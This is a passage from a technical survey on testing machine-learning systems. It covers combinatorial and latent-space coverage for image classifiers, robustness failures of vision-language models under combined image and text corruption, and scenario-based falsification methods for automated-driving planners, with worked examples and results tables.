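The forest averages outcomes from the training tests, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest among the 91 measured combinations. In the experiments, accuracy tended to fall as more changes were combined. The forest will overestimate accuracy where three changes do more damage than any two.

### Failures that smaller test sets miss

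In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tracked individual questions instead of average accuracy. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They damaged the pictures in five ways, including blur and compression, and the wording in five ways, including typing errors and characters that text-recognition software confuses. Each kind of damage had four strengths, so every question had 20 × 20 = 400 tests with both the picture and the wording damaged, 40 with only one of them damaged, and one with neither.

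Wan and Wang ran all 441 tests on every question, then looked only at the questions that a model had answered correctly in all 41 simpler tests. This let them calculate how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 joint tests per question. The results for two models in Alibaba's Qwen family were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed all 41 simpler tests | 540 | 658 |
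| Of these, failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Vulnerable questions found by 25 random joint tests | 43% | 44% |
| … by a pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| … by the strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| … by an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays worked better than random tests but worse than trying the strongest damage first. Choosing tests based on where other models fail worked best. This supports Hamlet and Taylor's advice to test where failures are likely. Even among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL failed another joint test.

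In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred and also when the question contained a few confused characters. With both, it answered "brown". The number of factors in this failure depends on how the tester defines the categories. Wan and Wang's arrays use four categories: the kind of picture damage, its strength, the kind of text damage, and its strength. The failure needs one particular value of each, so pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee finding it. If the tester instead combines each kind of damage with its strength, so that "blur at strength 1" is a single value, there are two categories with 20 values each. The failure then involves two factors, but covering all pairs requires all 400 tests.

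The Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual joint tests, so a user who meets one random combination faces a small risk. The figures of 26 to 29 per cent are higher because each question had 400 chances to fail. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred in a second run. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures by hand and upheld 57 after settling disputes about wording and grading. The models had only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail at different rates.

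### Same categories, different results

A network can give different answers for two photographs that agree in every category. Video frames a thirtieth of a second apart usually share all their category values, although the scene moves slightly between them. The shift tests described earlier found many photographs whose answer changed after a slight shift. No category in even a detailed scene model would separate a photograph from its shifted copy, so the uniformity hypothesis fails within cells.

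Cheng and Yan propose refining the categories, which works when a person can name the cause, such as snow. It doesn't work for a shift of three pixels, because refining the categories for every such case would eventually leave one image per class. Where refinement works, it can require relatively few new tests. Gladisch and colleagues had a road model with 15 categories and 420 tests, all of which implicitly assumed normal road friction. Adding a friction category with three values besides normal required 63 new tests.

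Another option is to test several images per cell and estimate a failure rate, without assuming that all images in a cell behave alike. If 59 random images from one cell all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the network fails on less than 5 per cent of that cell. This takes 1,239 images for the 21 cells in the junction array and 543,744 for all 9,216 cells. The images must be independent, so the tester can't use 59 frames from one video of one street. A later section covers sampling within a class.

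Coverage is easiest to defend as a check for missing data, because this use assumes nothing about how the network behaves. If no test image shows a cyclist in fog, passing the tests provides no direct evidence about cyclists in fog. Developers can then collect the missing images, as *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes for urban driving data, or generate them, as Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel do.

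This check requires a value for every category in every image, and most datasets don't have such labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes using large pretrained models to assign the labels, with an extra step to allow for the models' mistakes. A wrong label can hide a gap in coverage. For example, if a model mistakes a motorcyclist for a cyclist in the only foggy image, the combination of cyclist and fog will be counted as covered.

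Coverage also can't reveal a gap in a property that nobody listed. Ordinary software testing has a similar limit. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, by NIST researchers Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), says that combinatorial tests can locate bugs that depend on indirect factors only if those factors are present during testing. In the junction model of Gladisch and colleagues, a person's pose is pedestrian, jogger or cyclist. Someone in a wheelchair fits none of these values, so a test set can reach 100 per cent coverage for every *t* without including any wheelchair users.

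## Cells in the latent space of a generative model

The junction model had no value for a wheelchair user because nobody thought to include one. Several research groups have tried to avoid handwritten categories by training a generative model on the same kind of images as the network under test and dividing the generative model's latent space into cells. The learned codes replace categories such as weather, road type and pose.

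### The manifold hypothesis

The dSprites test set contains 737,280 black-and-white pictures, each showing one shape in 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures vary in only five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. About 10^1,233 black-and-white pictures of that size are possible.

The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to real-world data. It is the claim that such data lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses it to argue that testers should measure coverage only on this surface. Nobody has an exact description of the surface for photographs, so testers have to learn an approximation from examples.

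### How a variational autoencoder arranges its codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the decoder receives a random number drawn from that normal distribution. Training minimises

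$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\sum_j \tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The first term is small if the decoder's image resembles the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any difference from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In an ordinary VAE, β is 1. A code number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 then has a penalty of 3.8. One with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, but it carries no information about the image.

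After training, therefore, only the numbers that help to rebuild the image have a substantial penalty. When Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six code numbers on dSprites, five of the numbers came to roughly control the five properties. The sixth remained noise, with an average penalty of 0.0014.

The penalty also pushes the combined codes of all training images towards a standard normal distribution, so a tester can generate a new image by drawing a random code from that distribution and decoding it. If a code has 20 numbers, its squared distance from the centre is a sum of 20 squares that average 1 each, and 99 per cent of random codes lie in a shell between 2.7 and 6.3 from the centre.

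In practice the codes don't match the normal distribution exactly. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) describes a two-stage VAE, in which a second VAE learns the actual distribution of the first one's codes. It also uses a conditional VAE, which takes the category as an extra input, so a tester can request a picture of a 4 and get the label with it.

### Byun's grid

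Byun divides each of the *d* code numbers into *k* intervals that hold equal shares of the training images. His manifold combination coverage is

$$\frac{\text{number of cells that contain at least one test}}{k^d}$$

In his example, 45 handwritten digits each have a two-number code. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives 100 cells, and the digits fall in 34 of them. Two of the 1s share a cell, and they do look very similar.

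Byun decodes points from the empty cells to show the tester what the test set is missing. One point decodes to a 0 that looks different from the 0s already in the set. Neuron coverage gives no comparable guidance on which image to add. Retraining the network under test doesn't change Byun's measure, because the measure doesn't use that network.

The grid soon becomes too large to fill. Twenty code numbers with three intervals each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, cells. Dola and colleagues put Byun's full grid at around 10⁸¹ cells for several datasets. As with scene categories, a tester can instead cover the interval combinations of only a few numbers at a time. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs with nine combinations each, or 1,710 in total. They also form 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each, or 30,780 in total.

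### Input distribution coverage

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used a VAE to check the images that existing test generators produce, and found that many were invalid. On one network for house numbers, DeepXplore's images reached 46.8 per cent *k*-multisection coverage, but the valid ones alone reached 30.7 per cent. Every image that contributed to the coverage of another tool, DeepConcolic, was invalid.

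Input distribution coverage, their later measure, excludes such images and counts combinations of intervals:

1. A detector rejects images that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into a code, using only the means, and the tester drops the code numbers that carry mostly noise.
3. The tester chooses a share of the distribution to cover, such as 99.99 per cent, and drops codes outside the corresponding shell.
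4. The tester divides each code number into intervals of equal probability. For four intervals, the edges are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. The coverage is the number of *t*-way combinations that the tests reach, divided by the number that can occur inside the shell.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four dSprites tests. The detector rejects one, an entirely black image. The codes of the other three have five useful numbers, each divided into four intervals. Together, these three tests cover 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55 per cent. Two more images, decoded from the missing intervals, raise coverage to 100 per cent.

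### Generating the tests with CIT4DNN

CIT4DNN, a tool by Dola and colleagues, instead starts by building a covering array whose values are the intervals, then picks a code from each row's cell and decodes it. The array contains only cells that overlap a chosen shell. With two code numbers and four intervals each, for example, the shell between distances 2.9 and 3.3 from the centre excludes the four cells around the centre, because their farthest corners are less than 1 away from it. If a code falls outside the shell, a solver moves it to a point inside both the shell and the cell.

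The shell also lets the tool target rare inputs. Dola and colleagues compared an ordinary region, holding 99 per cent of the probability, with a rare one between the 99.99 and 99.9999 per cent limits. They used 20 intervals per number, three-way combinations and five sets of images, including runway pictures for estimating an aircraft's heading and simulated road scenes for steering a car.

For each set, they trained two networks and counted a fault when the two disagreed. On the runway and driving images, the outputs counted as disagreeing only if they had opposite signs and differed by more than 5 per cent of the output range. The last column below is an upper limit on the disagreement rate, calculated from the networks' accuracy on real test images. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

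| Images | Tests in ordinary region | Disagreement, ordinary region | Disagreement, rare region | Highest possible disagreement on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14,658 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Clothing | 17,777 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| House numbers | 29,702 | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| Runways | 13,504 | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Simulated driving | 26,028 | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

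Dola and colleagues conclude that faults seem to become denser as inputs become rarer, and four of the five sets fit this. But even in the ordinary region, the classifiers disagreed at 1.7 to 2.2 times the maximum rate possible on the real test images. The generated images must be harder or less clear than real ones, so none of these rates estimates how often a network fails in use.

CIT4DNN is fast. For digits in the rare region, it covered every three-way combination with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion latent codes in an hour, and the 158,000 that fell in the region covered 88 per cent of the combinations. On ordinary digits, Sinvad, which searches a VAE's latent space for failures, found 842 disagreements in five hours. CIT4DNN found 671 with one array and 1,339 after reusing the array with its columns in a different order, which took 50 seconds.

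*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticizes CIT4DNN for looking for rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, which rare inputs may not expose. The driving images in the table are an example.

### Real images that the generator misses

Full coverage of the codes implies coverage of real inputs only if the decoder can produce something close to every real input. Dola and colleagues measured how well their candidate VAEs did this. They counted a real test image as reached if a generated image was closer to it than its fifth-nearest real neighbour, measuring distance in the features of another network. With equal numbers of generated and real images, a perfect generator would reach about 97 per cent, because the five nearest images, real or generated, would all be real in only one case in 32.

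CIT4DNN used VAEs that could generate near matches for 90 per cent of the runway test images, 77 per cent of the house numbers, 75 per cent of the digits, 57 per cent of the clothing and 27 per cent of the simulated driving images. The driving tests covered every three-way combination of intervals, but the VAE could not generate a near match for almost three-quarters of the real test images.

The method is even weaker on rare inputs. The rare region holds about one code in 10,000, so if the codes follow the normal distribution, only about six of the 60,000 training digits lie there, and the decoder has had almost no examples of such digits to learn from. The rise in disagreements on digits, from 5.2 to 19.6 per cent, may mean that the networks are worse at unusual digits, that the decoder draws worse digits, or both. Dola and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because their study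 of realism covered only the ordinary region. They expect images from too far out to stop resembling the training data, but haven't yet determined where.

"Rare" also describes the model's codes, not how often something occurs in the world. The algorithm counts codes unusually close to the centre as rare too, because few random codes lie there, but the pictures they produce may look ordinary.

Features that never appear in the training images get no cell. *TEASMA* (2023), which proposes another way of judging test sets, points out that input distribution coverage counts only inputs that follow the training distribution, whereas measures based on a network's units count all inputs. Leaving out television static is sensible, but suppose the training photographs include no wheelchair users and a tester adds a photograph of one. If the detector rejects it, the most informative test in the set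 adds nothing to the coverage. If the detector accepts it, the encoder places it among the codes of other pedestrians, and the report marks combinations as covered that may have nothing to do with wheelchairs.

### What a cell means

Anyone who reads the report can understand the value "night" in a scene model, but not "code number 7 in its third interval". In dSprites, the learned numbers happen to match properties that people can name, though Dola and colleagues acknowledge that one number can mix several properties and one property can be spread over several numbers. They argue that the measure doesn't need readable cells because the intervals together span all the variation that the VAE has learned. This is reasonable for a measure of variety, but a developer who wants to collect the missing data has to decode each gap and work out what the picture shows.

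A different VAE would also produce different cells. A standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so a decoder that first rotates every code generates the same images with the same probabilities, but the intervals stay aligned with the axes. Suppose a tester splits each of two code numbers at 0. The codes (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) then lie in different cells. After a rotation by 45 degrees they become (0.57, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.57), which lie in the same cell.

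Training favours some latent axes over others, but different kinds of VAE favour different ones. Dola and colleagues found that some concentrate the information in a few latent dimensions while others spread it over many. This changes the denominator of the coverage figure. With 20 intervals per dimension, nine useful dimensions give 672,000 three-way combinations and twelve give 1.76 million. In their experiments, the measure could distinguish varied test sets from uniform ones with every kind of VAE they tried. The choice of VAE still matters when comparing percentages from different VAEs or listing the classes that a test set has covered.

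### Several answers in one cell

Nothing in the training of a VAE makes the network under test behave uniformly within a cell. An ordinary VAE doesn't receive the labels. Byun's two-dimensional map of handwritten digits has an area where 4s and 9s mix, and he notes that a new image generated from it may look like both. A cell in that area can contain images with different correct labels. Duan and colleagues show a similar area between 8s and 9s, where a classifier gives the two categories nearly equal probability.

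With nine code numbers and 20 intervals for each, a three-way combination fixes the intervals of three numbers and leaves the other six free, so it contains 20⁶, or 64 million, cells. The 14,658 digit tests try each combination 1.8 times on average. This would be enough if three code numbers alone determined whether a network fails. Failure reports support a similar rule for ordinary software, but these studies of latent codes offer no such evidence. Since the code numbers depend on the VAE, it isn't clear why three of them should be enough.

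### Valid images and correct labels

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), who developed Sinvad, report in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that the space of images from their VAEs agrees well with what people consider realistic. But in the later comparison with Mimicry described above, people often recognised no category in Sinvad's images. Those images came from a search near a classifier's decision boundary, where unclear pictures are most likely, so images decoded from random codes may be recognisable more often.

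Automatic checks don't replace human judges. Merabishvili and colleagues used two numerical limits to screen out StyleGAN images that were too unlike the starting image, and showed people only those that passed. People still rejected many of the digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from the mixing search, but accepted nearly all the clothing images (22 to 25 of 25). Validity on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to validity on another. Only CIT4DNN's developers inspected its images.

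Images from diffusion models are better, although people still rejected about one in five of the ImageNet pictures from HyNeA, the tool described earlier. But diffusion models don't offer the same convenient grid, and HyNeA doesn't try to cover cells. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 16,384 random numbers. Dividing the range of each number into three intervals gives 1.2 billion pairwise combinations, and a single number usually doesn't control anything a person could name.

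A realistic generated image can still have the wrong label. A conditional VAE makes it more likely that a request for a 4 produces a 4, but sometimes it produces an image that most people would call a 9. If the network classifies that image as a 9, it is right, but the test counts a failure. Suppose this happens for 3 per cent of the generated images and the network misclassifies 1 per cent of the rest. The measured failure rate is then about 4 per cent, and about three quarters of the recorded failures are errors of the generator.

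CIT4DNN compares two networks because this avoids the need for labels. But two good networks can disagree about an image that is half 4 and half 9, so a person has to look at the disagreements before calling them faults. Two networks trained on the same photographs can also give the same wrong answer, and the comparison doesn't detect these shared mistakes.

### Comparing test sets with one model

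Latent cells are most useful for comparing test sets. If a tester encodes two sets of 5,000 road photographs with the same VAE, and the first covers 60 per cent of the three-way combinations and the second 40 per cent, the first set is more varied with respect to what this VAE has learned. Dola and colleagues report a positive correlation between their coverage measure and the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set, which gives the tester some reason to prefer the first.

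Neither figure is the network's failure rate in operation. A covering array doesn't include codes in proportion to how often they occur on the road, and the VAE's distribution reflects the training photographs, which may include a far higher share of sunny afternoons than real driving does. A proof over all codes would be limited to images that the decoder can produce. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), a review, concludes that testing with learned models of the data finds more meaningful faults and so helps developers repair a network, but can't give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

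The empty cells can still guide data collection. A developer can decode a few hundred of them into images and ask someone who knows the roads which images show situations a car could meet. If some show pedestrians half hidden by glare, for example, the developer can photograph such scenes and label them by hand. The resulting tests don't depend on the decoder's images or labels.

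## Scenario parameters and falsification in automated driving

Testers of an automated car can group driving situations and judge what the car does over several seconds, whereas pixel balls, scene categories and latent cells group single images. In a simulator, testers choose each car's starting position and speed, so a few numbers describe the whole situation. These numbers have ranges and boundaries, like the speed in the braking function.

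### From a sentence to five numbers

Engineers describe driving situations at three levels, which *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) traces back to their first definitions. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "another car cuts in ahead of the automated car on a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the sentence with parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has one value from each range.

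| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60 to 130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40 to 130 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1 to 7 s | 3 s |
| Braking of the other car afterwards | 0 to 8 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

A concrete scenario needs an oracle to become a test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. According to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), only concrete scenarios can become test cases, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios.

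A logical scenario is therefore a test class with five dimensions instead of 150,528, but it is still too large to test on a complete grid. With 20 steps per parameter, the grid has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they would take one computer about three years. A thousand computers would finish in just over a day, but they would have to repeat the work for every other logical scenario and possibly for every new version of the software.

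Testing on real roads takes even longer. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

### A requirement as a number

Falsification is a search for a scenario that violates a stated requirement. It works better if the tester can measure how close each run came to a violation. For a cut-in, a common measure is the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the requirement is that the TTC never falls below a threshold *c*, its robustness value for a scenario *x* is

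$$\rho(x)=\min_t \text{TTC}(x,t)-c$$

A positive robustness value means that the run passed, and a negative value means that it failed. "Robustness" here describes a single run, which differs from the word's meanings in software standards and in machine learning.

As an example, take a simple planner, the part of the software that decides how the car moves. It reacts to the other car after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, and the gap of *g* metres is closing at *w* metres per second, the smallest gap during the manoeuvre is

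$$d_{\min}=g-0.5\,w-\frac{w^2}{12}$$

In the concrete scenario above, *w* is 10 and *g* is 20, so the cars come within 6.7 metres of each other. The TTC falls to its minimum of 1.49 seconds partway through the braking, when the gap is 13.3 metres and the closing speed is 8.9 m/s. With a threshold of 0.5 seconds, the robustness value is 0.99.

For closing speeds above 3 m/s, the robustness value reaches 0 when the smallest gap is 0.75 metres. The boundary between passing and failing scenarios is therefore the curve *g* = 0.75 + 0.5*w* + *w*²/12. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the boundary is at 14.1 metres, so a tester can try 14 and 15 metres, just as one would try 29 and 30 km/h for the braking function.

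The rules for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, also contain such an edge. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane. It requires them to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if the TTC then exceeds *w*/12 + 0.35 seconds and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At *w* = 10 m/s, the rule applies to any gap above 11.8 metres. The simple planner collides at every gap below 13.3 metres, so a test at 12 metres shows that it violates the rule. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* cites a carmaker that derived logical scenarios for a lane keeping system from a UN regulation.

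### One evolutionary search, step by step

The tester of a real planner has no formula for the edge and has to find it by running simulations. An evolutionary search works like this:

1. It draws a first population of concrete scenarios, spread over the parameter ranges.
2. It simulates each one and calculates the robustness value.
3. It selects parents, favouring those with low values.
4. It combines the parameters of two parents (crossover) and changes some of them slightly (mutation).
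5. It simulates the new scenarios and keeps the most critical ones as the next population.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out, then reports every scenario with a negative value.

Applied to the simple planner, with only the closing speed and the gap allowed to vary, the first round could look like this:

| Scenario | Closing speed | Gap | Lowest TTC | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
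| A | 5 m/s | 30 m | 5.50 s | 5.00 |
| B | 10 m/s | 20 m | 1.49 s | 0.99 |
| C | 12 m/s | 40 m | 2.83 s | 2.33 |
| D | 15 m/s | 35 m | 1.71 s | 1.21 |
| B, mutated | 10 m/s | 17 m | 1.11 s | 0.61 |
| B and D combined | 15 m/s | 20 m | 0 s | −0.50 |

The search selects B and D as parents. None of the first four scenarios fails, but combining the closing speed of D with the gap of B leads to a collision. Pass/fail results alone would not have distinguished B and D from A and C.

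The search cannot distinguish between failures that have the same score. Every collision scores −0.5 here, whether the cars barely touch or crash at 15 m/s, so a tester who wants to find the worst crashes has to add impact speed to the measure. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SPHINX* that two scenarios can have the same score although the car failed for different reasons, such as noticing the other car too late in one and steering erratically in the other.

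### Other ways to choose the next run

Random sampling ignores earlier results. It wastes many runs on harmless cut-ins, but the runs are independent, so a tester can use them to estimate a failure rate.

Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier results to predict the robustness value of untried scenarios, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then runs the scenario that minimises, for example, the prediction minus twice its uncertainty. A prediction of 0.8 ± 0.1 gives 0.6 and one of 1.2 ± 0.6 gives 0, so it runs the second. The method suits slow simulations with few parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies it to a motion planner and reports failures in different types of critical zones. A comprehensive baseline analysis had already identified these zones, which made it possible to check that the search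 had found them.

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a sequence of decisions. At each step, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as how hard the other car brakes, and receives a reward for reaching a failure through disturbances that are likely to occur. According to Do and colleagues, it uses tree search or deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The method finds a plausible way for the car to fail, but it doesn't measure how often the car fails.

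Importance sampling does estimate this. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and corrects for it afterwards. If *p* is the probability density on the road, *q* the density used for testing and *n* the number of runs, the estimate is

$$P(\text{failure})\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\rho(x_i)<0\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is both fast and close, and the tester draws 500 of 1,000 runs from this group. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40 of them fail and no other run does, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 12,500 cut-ins. With 1,000 ordinary random runs, the tester would expect 0.08 failures and probably see none. Any error in *p*, which describes how often each kind of cut-in occurs on the road, leads directly to an error in the estimate.

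### Collisions that the car could not avoid

A search rewarded for collisions soon finds ones that no driver could prevent, such as a car that swerves into the lane one metre ahead. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) separates these from real faults with rules inspired by ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving. The standard defines 24 critical highway scenarios, 21 of them with two vehicles.

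Their rules are formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. A collision is invalid if the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the automated car from behind. With both cars able to brake at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the safe distance in metres, for speeds in metres per second, is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_{\text{behind}}^2-v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{10}+0.2\,v_{\text{behind}}+5$$

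If both cars drive at 90 km/h (25 m/s), this gives a safe distance of 10 metres. A car that cuts in 11 metres ahead counts as leaving enough room, although the car behind would cover that distance in less than half a second. If the tester chose a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 metres, and some valid failures (faults) would become invalid (unfair tests).

Dynasto uses reinforcement learning to train the other car to cause valid failures, then uses an evolutionary search to replay that car's manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two learned driving controllers in a two-dimensional simulator, with 4,000 runs per method and at least ten repetitions. Dynasto found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the trained car alone. Random actions did worst. An earlier method that rewarded all collisions equally did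 worse than an evolutionary search over fixed sequences of actions.

They also replaced the evolutionary search in the second stage with random starting conditions. On one controller, the evolutionary version found 31 per cent more failures. But when they grouped similar failures, the two versions found about the same number of groups, with no statistically significant difference. Random sampling was therefore nearly as good for finding the different kinds of failure. About 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes too close to another car or failing to brake for one. The experiments had only two cars and no cameras, so they don't show how well the method works on a complete driving system.

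### Fast and slow simulators

The result of a run also depends on the simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used both low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. Low-fidelity simulators give the driving software the true positions of all objects and simplify the car's physics. High-fidelity ones model the physics in detail and can also simulate the sensors, but took 1.8 to 4 times as long per run.

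Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, which gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of cases for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for the motion planner FrenetiX. Most of the matching verdicts were for harmless scenarios. Only 1.7 per cent of cases failed in both simulators, and at most about a quarter of the failures in one recurred in the other. The reported precision and recall imply that the fast simulator's false alarms outnumbered the failures it missed, although Sorokin and colleagues write that it mostly missed failures.

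Their tool, SimFusion, learns from such pairs to predict whether the simulators will agree on a new scenario. It uses the fast simulator if it expects agreement and the slow one otherwise. They compared it with searches that use only one simulator and with a surrogate, a model that predicts the robustness value and replaces the simulation when its prediction is clear enough. The table shows the average number of failures per search that were confirmed in the slow simulator.

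| Scenario | Time per search | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone, averaged over the three scenarios. Most of this gain didn't depend on the prediction. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version that chose the simulator at random for each run, and SimFusion beat it by only 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. The times in the table also exclude the paired runs needed for training, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Many of the failures are similar, so the 247 failures come from fewer than 247 defects.

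### When a search finds nothing

The zero in the table came from six searches with 3,675 runs in total. A tester with only the fast simulator would have had no confirmed failure to report for the cut-in, while searches in the slow simulator found 129 per search. SimFusion had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Sorokin and colleagues used the slow simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast one, and 20 per cent of the pedestrian crossings and 16 per cent of the lane changes failed.

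Even with a perfect simulator, a search that finds no failures proves little without a further argument. For random testing, the formula given earlier provides one. If failures fill 1 per cent of the parameter space, 300 independent runs have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. This calculation doesn't work for 300 runs of an evolutionary search, because each run depends on the earlier ones and most of them may fall in one small region that contains no failures. A later section explains how to calculate limits on the share of the space that failures fill.

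The other argument uses coverage and works like the certified radius around a picture. With the simple planner and a closing speed of 10 m/s, shortening the gap by a metre lowers the robustness value by at most a third of a second until it reaches 0. If a test passes with a value of 0.4 seconds, all gaps up to 1.2 metres smaller must pass as well. A tester can cover the whole range with enough such tests. But this requires a limit on how fast the value changes, and a comparison in the planner's code can make the value jump.

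Neither argument covers parameters outside the model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping term doubles from *w*²/12 to *w*²/6, and scenario B, which passed with a value of 0.99, ends in a collision. No search over the five parameters would find this collision, because road friction isn't one of them. Recorded drives can reveal some omissions. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can identify concrete scenarios in highway recordings and assign each one to an existing logical scenario or create a new one.

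### Classes and boundaries in planner code

Planners often consist of ordinary handwritten code with comparisons, so the classic techniques apply again. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The planner's code sorts traffic situations into 14 types, called scenes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and allows 80 transitions between them. The scenes are test classes in Cantone's sense, since the scene determines which part of the code runs. Kim and colleagues could test 30 of the transitions, which they combined with 32 kinds of behaviour by another vehicle to generate 20,635 tests. Of these, 520 ended in a collision, a car that stayed stuck, or a failed mission, and the researchers traced these failures to 15 causes.

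One cause was a boundary fault. The planner treats a neighbouring lane as reachable if the distance between the two lanes' centres is less than their average width plus 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner ruled out the lane change without reporting it. A boundary value analysis of this comparison would include 3.79 and 3.81 metres and lead a tester to ask whether 0.3 metres is enough.

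Kim and colleagues also measured code coverage. Their tests covered 63 per cent of the branches in the planner's code, and the measurement shows which branches remain untested. Learned planners, such as the controllers in the Dynasto experiments, have no such branches. But their inputs are still only a few positions and speeds, so a tester can map where they fail.

### A camera network in the loop

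With a camera, one concrete scenario no longer determines one input. The same five numbers fit a white car at noon and a grey car at dusk. In the simple planner, a detection delay of *τ* seconds puts the edge between passing and failing at

$$g=0.75+\tau w+\frac{w^2}{12}$$

If the network needs 0.5 seconds to recognise the white car and 1 second to recognise the grey one, the boundary between passing and failing at 10 m/s moves from a gap of 14.1 metres to one of 19.1 metres. Between these gaps, the result depends on properties such as colour that none of the five parameters describe. Tests at 14 and 15 metres with the white car therefore show little about the grey one.

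The tester can add image properties to the search, but many of them have no natural order. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) searches over a road, a type of camera disturbance and its intensity. Evolutionary search works poorly with unordered types, so the tool first ranks them by the strength of their effect. The default search takes up to 7,500 runs of 30 seconds each, or up to 62.5 hours at real-time speed. Mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur in the vision-language tests described earlier, which suggests caution about such rankings.

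### From the simulator to the road

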